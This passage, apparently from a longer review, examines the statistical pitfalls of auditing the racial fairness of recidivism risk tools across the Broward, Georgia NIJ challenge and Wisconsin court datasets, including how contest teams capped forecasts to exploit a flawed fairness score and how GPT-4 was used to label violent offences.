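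The Broward file can still reveal large disparities in its larger groups. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, searched every combination of race, sex and age among 6,781 people for false positive rates at least 5% above the average. They traced much of the disparity among Black defendants to the younger ones. Their search for low positive predictive values could flag only three overlapping groups: women, women under 25 and white women under 25. This fits ProPublica's finding that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men.

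Fixed age bands can hide a problem that begins at, for example, 21. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a method that searches for the age at which a model's errors change. But for categories with no natural order, such as race, one version of the method uses half the data to rank the categories and leaves only half for the test, which is a serious drawback when groups are small.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proposes a different test for small groups. It uses the usual normal-curve test only if each prediction went to at least 30 people inside the group and at least 30 outside it. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts by treating every combination of rates as equally plausible and then updates on the data.

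An example from the Adult census data shows why the switch is needed. One test set contained two girls under 18 in the racial category "Other". The normal-curve method put the gap between their rate of favourable predictions and everyone else's at between −20.4 and −19.2 points, an interval only 1.2 points wide for a group of two. When everyone in a group gets the same prediction, the estimated rate is 0% or 100%, so p(1 − p) is zero and the formula assigns no uncertainty to that rate. The Bayesian interval for the same gap ran from −19 to +49 points.

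The paper also randomly split the Broward data into training and test sets 20 times. For one small group, a fixed limit of ten points flagged the model as unfair in roughly half of the splits, depending on who was in the test set. The size-adaptive test did not detect a disparity in any of the splits.

The new test does not extract more information from a small group, and below a certain group size no result can be significant. For example, if a model gives 90% of the whole population an unfavourable prediction, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can show that the group is disadvantaged, even if every member gets the unfavourable prediction. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the smallest detectable disparity for a group of a given size the "resolution limit" of fairness. The limits are worse for error rates, which are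 calculated from only some of the group's members, than for rates of favourable prediction, which are calculated from all of them.

### Verdicts close to a limit

Auditors often pass or fail a model by comparing its error gap with a fixed limit, such as five percentage points. When the confidence interval for the gap contains the limit, details unrelated to fairness can decide whether the model passes.

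*Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) kept the models, records and cutoffs the same and changed only how computers carried out the calculations. The models predicted income, employment, mortgage decisions and hospital readmissions, not reoffending. Ordinary changes in arithmetic altered a few individual decisions but none of the verdicts under the main tests chosen in advance. Reduced-precision settings, which companies commonly use when running models, changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the five-point limit, and none of the other 43.

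One language model failed an employment audit with a gap of 5.7 points between men and women, then passed with a gap of 4.2 points when run at lower precision. Lower precision also raised the share of people it selected from 45% to 54%. When Zhang and Chu made it select the same number of people at both precisions, it failed both times.

The contrast between 6 of 17 and 0 of 43 suggests a pattern but doesn't establish a rule, because Zhang and Chu drew it after seeing the results, and at a different cutoff they found a verdict that flipped even though its interval excluded the limit. Many court tools are also less exposed to this problem than the models in the study, because they add up small whole numbers, and computers get the same total in all but the most compressed formats. More generally, a wide interval in a file like Broward's leaves many verdicts so close to the limit that small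 choices, such as which defendants go into the test set, can change them.

### When large samples mislead

Larger samples solve these problems, but they also make very small gaps statistically significant. With 100,000 non-reoffenders in each group and false positive rates near 22%, a gap of 0.4 percentage points is significant. Significance means that the gap is probably not zero, but it may still be too small to matter.

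One way to judge a gap's importance is to apply Chouldechova's hypothetical sentencing rule, again with twelve months between the longest and shortest sentences. Under that rule, a gap of 0.4 points adds about a day and a half to the average sentence of the disadvantaged group's non-reoffenders, a three-point gap adds 11 days, and the Broward gap adds more than two and a half months. Averages can make the harm look milder than it is, because a three-point gap means that three more of every hundred such people serve an extra year. A gap of 0.4 points means four more in every thousand, which may still matter for a tool used on hundreds of thousands of people.

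If base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool with equal positive predictive values cannot also have exactly equal error rates. It will fail a test of exact equality once the sample is large enough, but that failure already follows from the difference in base rates.

Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, demonstrated a related problem with simulated cities. They made the decisions in these cities fair, but let bad outcomes cluster in certain neighbourhoods for reasons unrelated to the protected group. Some of the clusters overlapped by chance with the areas where the group lived. An auditor whose model of a fair city ignored clustering mistook this overlap for discrimination, and did so more often as the sample grew:

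| Residents in the audit | Fair cities flagged, clustering ignored | Fair cities flagged, clustering roughly modelled | Fair cities flagged, true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 11.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| 800 | 16.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| 1,600 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 5.0% |

The audit was meant to flag 5% of fair cities. In a small sample, noise hides much of the difference between the auditor's model of a fair city and a real one. A larger sample reveals the difference but doesn't correct the model, so the auditor mistakes the model's error for unfair decisions. Even the rough model of clustering, which worked well for 400 residents, flagged twice the intended share of fair cities at 1,600.

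### Fixing the gap that matters

By deciding before the audit how large a gap would matter, an auditor can avoid both failing a tool over a negligible gap in a large sample and passing one merely because the sample is too small to detect a gap. The auditor should base this margin on the consequences of an error, such as extra days in jail, and not on the sample. If the whole confidence interval for the gap lies beyond the margin, the gap is too large. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the gap is acceptable. If the interval crosses the margin, the audit is inconclusive.

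The timing matters because an auditor who has seen the results can choose a margin that produces the verdict they prefer. For the same reason, Jafta and colleagues want regulators to define a fair system before anyone examines the outcomes. They also warn against using a cutoff calibrated elsewhere. In their simulations, one calibrated on cities without clustering flagged 18% to 25% of fair cities with clustering, depending on the size of the audit.

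Auditors should also choose the statistical method in advance. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of whether updating a model had changed its error gap, with a margin of half a point. Under one common way of calculating intervals, 78 audits reached a correct conclusion, 3 reached a wrong one and the rest were inconclusive. Under a second method, applied to the same data, 376 reached a correct conclusion and 43 a wrong one. An auditor eager for a clear answer would prefer the second method, although a larger share of its conclusions were wrong.

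The Broward sample is too small to show reliably that a model's false positive gap is below three percentage points. Tests of whether a gap lies within a margin usually require the whole 90% confidence interval to fall within that margin. On a 30% test set, the interval extends 4.7 points either side of the estimate, so no result could pass. With the whole file, a tool with no gap would pass only about one time in five. To give such a tool an 80% chance of passing, an auditor would need about 3,300 non-reoffenders in each group. Finding that many among Hispanic defendants would take about 5,200 Hispanic defendants, ten times as many as the file contains.

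## The Georgia parole forecasting data

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Justice Department, released a dataset about four times the size of the Broward file. It covers people whom Georgia released from prison on parole between 2013 and 2015. *Challenge Accepted?* (Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), a critique from the American Civil Liberties Union, gives their number as 25,835. NIJ offered $723,000 in prizes for forecasts of who would be arrested again, and some prizes took racial fairness into account. Even with this larger sample, teams could satisfy the badly designed fairness score by labelling nobody high risk, and a later significance test exaggerated the evidence more than tenfold.

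### What the records contain

Georgia's parole agency supplied most of the variables, including sex, age band, education, gang affiliation, prison offence, time served and parole conditions. It also supplied records from the parole period, such as drug tests, jobs and missed programme sessions. Arrest and conviction records came from the state's criminal history repository. To protect privacy, NIJ grouped ages into bands and homes into 25 areas.

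The dataset has no COMPAS scores, but it includes the risk score and supervision level that Georgia gave each person at the start of parole. Jegede and colleagues object that these make the task partly circular. Officers watch people on higher supervision levels more closely, which creates more chances for an arrest. A model trained on the data can then use the supervision level as a sign of danger.

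NIJ kept only the records of Black and white people. The original data had fewer than 500 Hispanic people and fewer than 100 in each remaining category, and NIJ removed them all because they might have been identifiable. The dataset is therefore less useful for research on Hispanic defendants than the Broward file, which has 509. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) adds that state officials assigned the racial categories and may have recorded some Hispanic people as white.

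The outcome is an arrest in Georgia for a new felony or misdemeanour, recorded separately for the first, second and third years after release. The rates below combine White and colleagues' figures for men and women.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14,847 | 10,988 |
| New arrest in year 1 | 31% | 28% |
| New arrest in year 2, among those with none before | 25% | 25% |
| New arrest in year 3, among those with none before | 20% | 19% |
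| New arrest within three years | 59% | 56% |

The three-year base rates differ by only about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 12 or 13 in Broward. Chouldechova's identity implies that a tool with equal positive predictive values and false negative rates would have a much smaller gap in false positive rates in Georgia than in Broward, so a small gap in Georgia is not evidence that COMPAS should have had one in Florida.

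About 6,100 Black and 4,800 white people had no new arrest within three years. With false positive rates near 22%, the minimum detectable gap between the two groups' rates is about 2.2 points, half the figure for Broward. On a 30% test set, the minimum is 4.1 points, so even with this dataset, a gap of two or three points in a newly trained model would often go undetected.

### Clues from after release

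The records of life on parole have a flaw that a larger sample would not fix. According to the National Institute of Justice, they cover a person's whole time under supervision or, for those arrested, the time up to the arrest. Suppose two people each hold one job. Police arrest the first after two months, giving a rate of six jobs a year. The second completes three years without an arrest, giving a rate of a third of a job a year. The job rate therefore partly reveals the outcome that a model is supposed to predict.

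Several winning teams noticed such clues, which data scientists call leakage. Porter and Mohler (2022), in *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA*, found that none of the 534 people in the training data with a missing employment figure had a new arrest, so they set the forecast to zero for the 274 such people in the test data. Carroll, Carson and colleagues (2022), a team from the software company SAS, estimated in *Accounting for Racial Bias in Recidivism Forecasting, Year 3 Male Parolees Report* that leaked information accounted for 72% of the influence of all variables on their best model's forecasts. They advised against using any model from the contest for future decisions.

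NIJ left these records out of the test data for the first round, when teams forecast arrests in the first year, but included them in the second and third rounds. The first round's results are therefore more trustworthy.

### A fairness score that rewarded trivial forecasts

NIJ gave teams data on 18,028 people to train their models and held back the outcomes of 7,807 more. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with a new arrest counted as 1 and no arrest as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% for everyone scores 0.25.

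For the fairness prizes, NIJ treated a forecast of 50% or more as a prediction of arrest and calculated false positive rates for each racial group, separately for men and women. The final score, where higher is better, was:

Score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR for Black people − FPR for white people|)

Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, tested how models would score under this formula. They built models of first-year arrests on half of the contest's training data and tested them on the other half, with men and women together. An ordinary linear regression had a Brier score of 0.192 and false positive rates of 4.8% for Black people and 3.0% for white people. Its contest score was 0.808 × 0.982, or about 0.793.

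They then lowered every forecast of 50% or more to 49.99%. The model no longer predicted an arrest for anyone, so both false positive rates were zero, which removed the penalty. The Brier score stayed at 0.192 because few forecasts had been above the cutoff and most of those moved only slightly. The contest score rose to 0.808. To reach that score without capping its forecasts, the model would have needed a Brier score of about 0.177. For first-year forecasts for men, the best and worst prize-winning Brier scores differed by only about 0.002.

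A forecast with no information about individuals scores well. About 29.8% of people in this data had a new arrest in the first year. Assigning everyone that probability yields a Brier score of 0.209 and a contest score of 0.791, slightly above the 0.787 from Mohler and Porter's logistic regression.

Several teams capped their forecasts in the contest itself. Porter and Mohler capped theirs for women and placed first, third and second in the three rounds. In *National Institute of Justice Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (2022), Circo and Wheeler kept every forecast at or below 0.499 and placed second, third and fifth in fairness categories. Carroll and colleagues used a cap of 0.4999 and called the resulting lack of bias "somewhat artificial". In *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* (2025), Circo and Wheeler described their solution to the fairness problem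 as "trivial".

Such forecasts are useless for deciding who needs closer supervision or more help. At a cutoff of 50%, Circo and Wheeler's uncapped second-year model already missed 84% of the people with a new arrest, and the capped version missed all of them.

Chance was another reason to cap forecasts. To show how small numbers could produce a large penalty, Circo and Wheeler imagined ten white and ten Black women with forecasts above the cutoff, of whom four white women and two Black women had no new arrest. They called this a 20-point gap in false positive rates, but they divided by the number of women labelled high risk. The contest divided by all women without a new arrest, roughly 480 white and 260 Black women in the first round, so both rates would be about 0.8% and the gap less than a tenth of a point. Their concern is still reasonable on a smaller scale, because if both true rates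 were 2%, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly one point, and winning scores often differed only in the third or fourth decimal place.

NIJ interpreted the results more favourably. White and colleagues reported that winning entries had much smaller fairness penalties than the average entry, and thought this suggested that the winners had predicted arrests among women more fairly. NIJ concluded in a summary that fairness seemed to have improved along with accuracy. There is a simpler explanation in the teams' own reports for at least some of the small penalties. White and colleagues had themselves noted that NIJ's simplest comparison models received no penalty because they predicted no arrests.

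### Changing the cutoff and the formula

The 50% cutoff hid a large disparity. Mohler and Porter repeated their test with a cutoff of 30%, close to the share of people with a new arrest in the first year.

| Linear regression | FPR, Black | FPR, white | Contest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% cutoff | 4.8% | 3.0% | 0.793 |
| 50% cutoff, forecasts capped | 0% | 0% | 0.808 |
| 30% cutoff | 48.5% | 35.4% | 0.702 |
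| 30% cutoff, forecasts capped | 0% | 0% | 0.798 |

The same model has a gap of about two points at one cutoff and 13 at the other. Carroll and colleagues recommended setting the cutoff at each year's arrest rate, which would have exposed gaps like this one. But the table also shows that capping would still have been profitable at a lower cutoff.

Circo and Wheeler wanted agencies to choose a cutoff according to the costs and benefits of closer supervision, or the number of people their officers could supervise. Since a contest organiser can rarely work that out, they suggested averaging results over several cutoffs. They also proposed replacing the multiplication with a sum, in which lower is better:

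Score = Brier score + λ × gap in false positive rates

They suggested setting λ, the weight of the fairness penalty, to 0.1. This reduces the penalty for gaps that arise by chance but still leaves an incentive to cap predictions at a 50% cutoff. The linear regression would score 0.194 uncapped and 0.192 capped.

Combining the sum with a 30% cutoff works better. Based on Mohler and Porter's figures, the capped regression would score about 0.202. A version that lowers the scores of Black people above the cutoff by a fixed amount would score about 0.194 and still label many people high risk. The two are almost tied under NIJ's formula. However, the adjusted version treats people with the same forecast differently by race, and Mohler and Porter acknowledge that it violates fairness between individuals.

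Capping forecasts would also have satisfied a penalty on the gap in false negative rates, although Porter and Mohler write that they would not have capped theirs under such a rule. If nobody is classified as high risk, the false negative rate is 100% in both groups and the gap is again zero. Any penalty based only on a gap has this weakness, which supports another of Circo and Wheeler's suggestions, that evaluators judge accuracy and fairness separately.

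### A test statistic of 38.56

After the contest, NIJ published the full dataset with outcomes. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) used it to train four models and test whether the models' racial gaps could be due to chance. The aim was good, but the study makes the evidence look far stronger than it is.

Joshi describes the dataset as having 250,000 observations, about ten times the true number. The study's tables add up to 25,750 people, 10,949 white and 14,801 Black. Joshi divided them into 250 groups, or folds, of exactly 103 people each. He tested models on each fold after training them on the others, then used a t-test to compare the average rates for Black and white people across the folds.

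The study's labels are also easy to misread because "positive" means a prediction of no new arrest. Its "false positives" are people who were arrested again after the model predicted they would not be, and most researchers would call these false negatives. For the most accurate model, a form of gradient boosting, Joshi found that the study's false positive rate was 2.2 percentage points higher for white people, with a test statistic of 38.56.

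An ordinary two-proportion test, which divides the gap by the standard error introduced earlier, gives a statistic of about 3.3. The calculation uses roughly 8,700 Black and 6,200 white people with a new arrest, and rates of about 18% and 20% inferred from Joshi's tables. With 250,000 people, the statistic would be only about 10, and reaching 38.56 would take more than three million people.

The same recalculation for the model's other gaps gives similar results:

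| Gap in the gradient boosting model | Size | Joshi's statistic | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to have no new arrest | 4.7 points | 83.90 | 7.6 |
| False negative rate (Joshi's "false positive") | 2.2 points | 38.56 | 3.3 |
| False positive rate (Joshi's "false negative") | 5.4 points | 64.18 | 5.9 |

The first row is the firmest check, since Joshi's tables supply every number needed for it.

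A t-test on 250 folds of this size should also give about 3.3, so dividing the data into folds does not explain the difference. A typical fold has about 25 white people with a new arrest, so one extra mistake changes the white rate by four percentage points. The rates would have to vary between folds by only about 0.6 points to produce a statistic of 38.56, which is practically impossible with so few people. The published results do not show where the calculation went wrong.

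All three gaps in the table remain statistically significant after the correction, so Joshi's finding of racial disparities in this model still holds. For the logistic regression model, Joshi reports a significant gap of 0.1 points in the opposite direction and interprets it as apparent "reverse discrimination", but this gap is less than a quarter of its standard error, so it is not statistically significant.

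The 5.4 points in the last row are the gap in false positive rates as ProPublica defined them, so this is the figure to compare with ProPublica's 21-point gap. A reader who relied on Joshi's labels would use the 2.2 points instead and get the direction wrong. The model wrongly predicted a new arrest more often for Black people and missed one more often for white people. Chouldechova's identity would give about 3.5 of the 5.4 points for these base rates if both groups had the model's overall positive predictive value and false negative rate.

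## How the Wisconsin court dataset was built

Five researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford built the Wisconsin dataset from public court records. In *WCLD*, Ash, Goel and colleagues (2023) argue that academics have had to rely on a few small datasets, which cannot settle many of the open questions about whether risk tools are useful and fair. They credit the Broward file with drawing attention to the problem but consider it too small and narrow. Their dataset covers 72 counties and 19 years of cases, and has 57 times as many rows as the Georgia one. It includes large samples from five racial groups, and codes that let researchers compare judges and counties without knowing their names.

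Ash and colleagues write that biases in recorded outcomes are difficult or even impossible to remove from any dataset, and they do not claim that a larger one solves the problem. They see this as a reason to give critical researchers access to the data, including those who question whether courts should use algorithms at all. This is a good argument for giving access to people who study the records closely, but a weaker one for people who download the data as a benchmark, since some users of the Broward file still repeat an error that Barenstein corrected in 2019.

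### From 11 million records to 1.5 million

Wisconsin's courts publish case records on the Wisconsin Circuit Court Access (WCCA) website, which dates from 1999. In May 2020 Ash and colleagues paid the Wisconsin Supreme Court $12,500 for a year's access to a service that lets software download the records in bulk. They requested every case number in each county from 1970 to 2020 and received about 11 million records, about 2.5 million of them criminal, then left out several kinds of case.

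| Left out | Reason |
|---|---|
| Cases from before 2000 | Early records are sparse and incomplete, so they serve only to count prior offences |
| Cases decided after 2018 | The records end in 2020, too early for two years of follow-up |
| Dismissed cases | They did not lead to a conviction |
| Cases with only forfeiture charges | Wisconsin law does not treat these as crimes |
| Defendants without a usable entry for sex or race | Researchers could not assign them to a group |

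The remaining 1,476,967 cases are about 59% of the criminal records.

Leaving out dismissed cases fits Ash and colleagues' purpose of predicting reoffending at sentencing, but it makes the dataset a poor match for bail tools, which also score people whose cases are later dismissed. The researchers may have had little choice. Since March 2018, the Wisconsin Circuit Court Access website has shown criminal cases that end entirely in dismissal or acquittal for only two years, according to its *Changes to WCCA case display and modifier placement*. If the paid service follows the same rule, most older dismissed cases had disappeared before the download began.

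A quarter of the cases are criminal traffic offences, and 85% of those involve driving while intoxicated or driving after losing a licence. Among Hispanic defendants, traffic offences make up 45% of cases. New traffic offences seem to count as recidivism, so a model trained on the dataset is partly predicting whether someone will drive illegally again.

### Linking one person's cases

Court records identify cases, not people, so Ash and colleagues linked each person's cases by matching first name, last name and date of birth, as ProPublica did. A woman who takes a new surname when she marries therefore appears as two people in the data, and her earlier and later offences are not linked. The researchers acknowledge this weakness but, unlike ProPublica, give no error rate for their matching.

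Each case lists one race for the defendant, but according to WCCA, this entry is subjective and usually comes from the agency that filed the case. About 5% of defendants were listed as Caucasian in some cases and as one other race in others. Ash and colleagues used the non-Caucasian entry for these people when measuring fairness. For most of them, it was also the more frequent entry. They removed another 0.6% or so of defendants, whose records listed more than two races or two races other than Caucasian.

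The rule for the 5% of defendants with conflicting race entries could affect comparisons between groups. If these defendants had only an average number of cases each, they would account for about 74,000 rows, more than the Native American group. They probably account for more, because a person needs at least two cases before the entries can conflict. The rule therefore assigns many repeat defendants to the smaller groups, which raises those groups' recorded reoffending rates and lowers the Caucasian rate, compared with assigning them to the larger groups. A separate column lists every race recorded for each person, so researchers can reassign these people and check whether their results change.

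### Incomplete criminal histories

For each case, Ash and colleagues counted the defendant's earlier felonies, misdemeanours and criminal traffic offences, using records from as far back as 1970. They warn that the counts may be too low for older cases. Part of the reason is that counties computerised their records at different times and some left out older cases, according to Wisconsin Circuit Court Access' *Frequently asked questions*. Court clerks also generally keep misdemeanour files for 20 years and most felony files for 50, according to a briefing from the Wisconsin Legislature (2019). Many misdemeanour records from the 1990s were therefore probably gone by 2020.

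Suppose one man has a misdemeanour conviction from 1995 and is sentenced again in 2000, and another has one from 2010 and is sentenced again in 2015. Their histories are the same, but the first man may appear in the dataset with a clean record and the second with one prior offence. A model trained on both periods would then give them different risk estimates.

The dataset is also missing expunged cases. Wisconsin judges can order a conviction expunged if the person is under 25 and successfully completes the sentence, and the website then stops showing the case. The missing cases probably belong disproportionately to young people who did not reoffend. If so, the dataset overstates reoffending in that age group.

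### The two-year window and the 180-day cutoff

Ash and colleagues define recidivism as a new offence within two years of the judgment. Because they dropped dismissed cases, their measure appears to count new convictions, whereas ProPublica counted arrests.

Jail time complicates the definition. Ash and colleagues give the example of three defendants who spend one year, 22 months and two years in jail after judgment. The first has a year left in which to reoffend, the second has two months and the third has none. Counting from release would solve this, but the researchers had no jail or prison records. They knew only the sentence, and people often serve more or less than that.

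The dataset records the outcome as missing whenever the sentence was longer than 180 days. Someone who serves exactly 180 days is free for only about 18 months of the two-year window, so the measure remains slightly biased towards a clean record for people with short jail terms. Excluding everyone with a jail sentence would have avoided this bias but discarded much more data.

The dataset also includes an alternative measure, which keeps cases with sentences of up to two years and extends the follow-up by the length of the sentence. It reduces the share of missing outcomes from 8.1% to 4.7% and hardly changes the overall reoffending rate (41.7% instead of 42.2%). But for people sentenced near the end of the period, the follow-up can run past the end of the records. Someone who received a two-year sentence in late 2018, for example, should be followed until late 2022, two years after the records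 stop.

The main measure may have the same fault to a lesser degree. The researchers finished collecting data in February 2021. If a new offence counts only after a conviction, many cases from late 2020 would still have been awaiting a verdict, so the recorded reoffending rate for people sentenced in 2018 would be too low.

The table gives the group counts and the results of the 180-day rule. The last column, calculated from the others, shows roughly how many cases are available for estimating false positive rates.

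| Group | Cases | Outcome missing | Recorded as reoffending, where known | Cases with no recorded new offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 964,922 | 6.7% | 40.3% | 537,000 |
| African American | 333,036 | 12.9% | 46.4% | 155,000 |
| Hispanic | 101,607 | 6.5% | 38.8% | 58,000 |
| Native American | 63,862 | 6.9% | 56.5% | 26,000 |
| Asian | 13,540 | 7.7% | 37.8% | 7,800 |

Outcomes are missing almost twice as often for African American defendants as for Caucasian ones because the cutoff depends on sentence length. *Judging Disparities* (Ash and Marangon, 2024), a later study of the same courts, reports average sentences of 407 days for African American defendants and 253 days for Caucasian defendants. Defendants with missing outcomes also probably differ from the rest, an example of the wider problem of selective labels.

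The missing outcomes create far more uncertainty than chance does. The recorded reoffending rate is 6.1 percentage points higher for African American defendants than for Caucasian defendants, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.2 points if the rows are independent. If all the African American defendants with missing outcomes would have reoffended and none of the Caucasian ones, the true difference would be about 16 points. Under the opposite assumption, the Caucasian rate would be about four points higher. Neither extreme is plausible, but collecting ten times as many rows in the same way would not narrow the range between them.

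The dataset also excludes offences outside Wisconsin, and Ash and colleagues have no estimate of how many there are. A person who lives near the Illinois border may reoffend in Illinois and appear in the data as someone who did not reoffend. Researchers can request the real names of the counties, so they could at least check whether recorded reoffending is lower near the state's borders.

### Why 1.5 million cases are not 1.5 million people

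Each row in the dataset is a case, so a person convicted six times between 2000 and 2018 has six rows, and the reoffending rate is a share of cases rather than people. In a group of ten people, for example, nine might have one case each and never reoffend, while the tenth has six cases, each less than two years after the last. The group produces 15 rows, five of which are followed by a new offence. The reoffending rate is then 33% of cases but 10% of people. The dataset's 42% is a share of cases, so it is not comparable with the 36% of people in the corrected Broward file.

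Repeated defendants also make error rates less precise than the number of rows suggests. If a model wrongly labels someone high risk in one case, it will probably do so in the next, because the person's sex, age at first offence and most of their criminal record are the same. The second row adds less information than a new person would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

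Here m is the number of rows per person and ρ is the correlation between a model's errors on the same person's rows. The effective sample size is the number of rows divided by the design effect. If everyone had three rows and the correlation were 0.5, the design effect would be 2, and 1.5 million rows would be equivalent to about 740,000 independent ones. When some people have many more rows than others, using the average number of rows for m understates the loss.

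The dataset is large enough to remain useful after a loss of this size. If every row were independent, the minimum detectable gap in false positive rates between African American and Caucasian defendants would be about 0.33 percentage points, assuming rates near 22%. A design effect of 2 raises this minimum to 0.47 points, still far below the 4.4-point minimum for Black and white defendants in Broward. For Native American and Caucasian defendants, the same design effect raises the minimum from about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

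Including the same person more than once probably distorts false negative rates more than false positive rates. A case counts towards the false positive rate only if the person goes two years without a new offence, so one person can contribute only a few such cases, unless a court decides several at once. But someone convicted every few months adds a row to the false negative calculation each time.

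Researchers can account for repeat defendants by randomly sampling people instead of rows when they calculate confidence intervals. They should also put all of a person's cases in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the training data will include cases from some test defendants, and the model's test results may look slightly too good. The dataset includes a code for each defendant and a ready-made split that keeps each person's cases together. It also includes a simpler split by case, so researchers need to state which one they used.

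### Violent offences labelled by GPT-4

Some tools predict violent reoffending separately, so Ash and colleagues wanted to mark which offences were violent. The court records contained about 45,000 different charge descriptions, too many to sort by hand. The researchers gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, an FBI definition of violent crime and asked it to label each description and explain the label.

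The researchers had no correct answers to compare GPT-4's labels with, so nobody knows how accurate the labels are. GPT-4 handled abbreviations and vague descriptions poorly, and it sometimes gave a different answer when the researchers repeated the question. The researchers chose the label themselves in a few of these cases but expect they missed others.

The definition itself was ambiguous. It listed four offences (murder and non-negligent manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery, and aggravated assault), then described violent crimes as those involving force or the threat of force. Misdemeanour battery generally fits the description but is not on the list. Battery accounts for 14% of misdemeanours, or about 92,000 cases, so how a few common charges are classified could substantially change the violent reoffending rate.

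The researchers published GPT-4's labels and explanations, which makes this problem fairly easy to investigate. If a Wisconsin lawyer labelled 400 descriptions, sampled in proportion to the number of cases that use them, researchers could probably estimate GPT-4's accuracy to within three or four percentage points. Until someone does this, studies of violent reoffending that use these labels are less reliable than studies of reoffending in general.

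### No scores from a tool in use

The dataset's main gap is the lack of scores from COMPAS or any other risk assessment tool. Researchers can train their own models on it and measure how often those models are wrong, but they cannot use it to measure how often the tools courts use are wrong. The dataset also has no information about a defendant's job, education or drug use, which some tools take into account. It has only neighbourhood averages from the 2010 census, regardless of the year of the case.

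The Broward file is therefore better evidence about COMPAS, despite its faults. But the Wisconsin data are more useful for questions about methods, such as whether changing a model narrows its error gap, because small changes can be detected in them.

### Privacy, access and later use

Anyone can search WCCA by name, but the website warns employers that discriminating against applicants because of a criminal record may break state law. Ash and colleagues removed names, addresses, birth dates, case numbers and the dates of events from their dataset. They replaced judges, counties and zip codes with identifiers, but will reveal the counties and zip codes to researchers on request.

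These steps make identifying people harder but probably not impossible, since a rare combination of age, offence, sentence and year could match a single case on the public website. Also, if a judge later expunges a case, WCCA will stop showing it, but copies of the dataset that researchers have already downloaded will still contain it.

The dataset is free under a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use and requires adapted versions to carry the same terms. The researchers also limit it to academic work. Anyone who wants the original records in bulk must sign an agreement and pay for an annual subscription, according to Wisconsin Circuit Court Access' *WCCA REST support*.

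Ash and Marangon used the original records of 1,029,314 cases from 2005 to 2017 and looked up the race and gender of the 564 judges who decided them. They found no evidence that white judges favoured white defendants. Black judges were harsher on Black defendants, but mainly in courts where most defendants were Black. Outside researchers could not repeat this study with the public dataset, because it identifies judges only by code and the offer to reveal codes does not cover judges.

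The study's appendix reports the accuracy and error rates of a model that predicts reoffending, and all eight figures match those in the 2023 paper to four decimal places. The study's sample is 30% smaller than the 2023 paper's, so the figures almost certainly describe the earlier model. Ash and Marangon also write in their main text that the two-year window begins at release, but their records do not contain release dates.

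The state has since combined court and arrest records itself. Wisconsin DOJ's *2025 Wisconsin Act 45* describes a public dashboard that draws on the same court service and on the state's criminal history repository. Linked records like these could show how many arrests never lead to a conviction, which the Wisconsin dataset cannot. But the law requires the department to publish only aggregated figures, so researchers cannot follow individuals. The repository is also incomplete because it accepts only arrests with fingerprints, and police do not submit them all.

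### Other large court records

Few public datasets combine large samples with criminal histories and later offences. Zilka, Butcher and Weller, in *A Survey and Datasheet Repository of Publicly Available US Criminal Justice Datasets*, identified 30 datasets in 2022 and wrote detailed descriptions of 15. Four of the 15 cover criminal charges and courts:

| Dataset | Size | Full criminal history | Reoffending |
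|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (Broward) | about 10,000 records | No, local offences only | Yes |
| NeuLaw (Harris County, New York City and Miami-Dade) | over 22.5 million records | No, partial for Harris County only | No |
| Virginia Pre-Trial Data Project | 22,986 defendants | Yes | Yes |
| JUSTFAIR (federal courts) | over 570,000 records | No | No |

JUSTFAIR, short for JUdicial System Transparency for Fairness through Archived/Inferred Records, covers federal sentences from 2001 to 2018 and names the judge in each case. Researchers can use it to compare sentences between judges or racial groups, but not to test predictions of reoffending, because it has no data on people after sentencing.

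The Virginia data, unlike Wisconsin's, include the risk score from a working tool and the information needed to recalculate it. They cover a full cohort of adults charged in October 2017, but follow these defendants only until the end of 2018 at the latest and do not identify which of them are Hispanic. Zilka and colleagues also found that researchers cannot link individual records across any of the surveyed datasets, so no one can, for example, fill the gaps in JUSTFAIR by looking up the same people in another file.

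A large collection of court cases can yield a much smaller research dataset, as Maryland's records show. The Client Legal Utility Engine (CLUE) contains 4.4 million District Court cases and 700,000 Circuit Court cases from 2012 to 2020. A legal aid group, the Maryland Volunteer Lawyers Service, collected them from the state's public search website (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2025, *Effort-aware Fairness*). To predict violent rearrests, *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar et al., 2025) required people arrested between 2016 and 2018, with four years of history and a year of follow-up. Cleaning the data and linking each person's records left about 25,000 defendants, roughly one for every 200 cases and no more than in the Georgia dataset. The licence prevents the researchers from publishing the cleaned version, so others would have to repeat the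 work.

That work remains laborious because courts design their systems to process cases. A court official told the Wisconsin Legislature (2019) that the state's system dates from the late 1980s and was built for case management, "not data production". The work is harder in New Orleans. *From Docket Minutes to Case Trajectories* (2026) describes software that visits the city's court website every day and extracts events from clerks' notes. One court there handles bail and another handles trials, and their case numbers do not match, so researchers have to join the two sets of records to follow a defendant from arrest to verdict. The joined records include only the cases that the software found.

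## What the Wisconsin experiments found about error gaps

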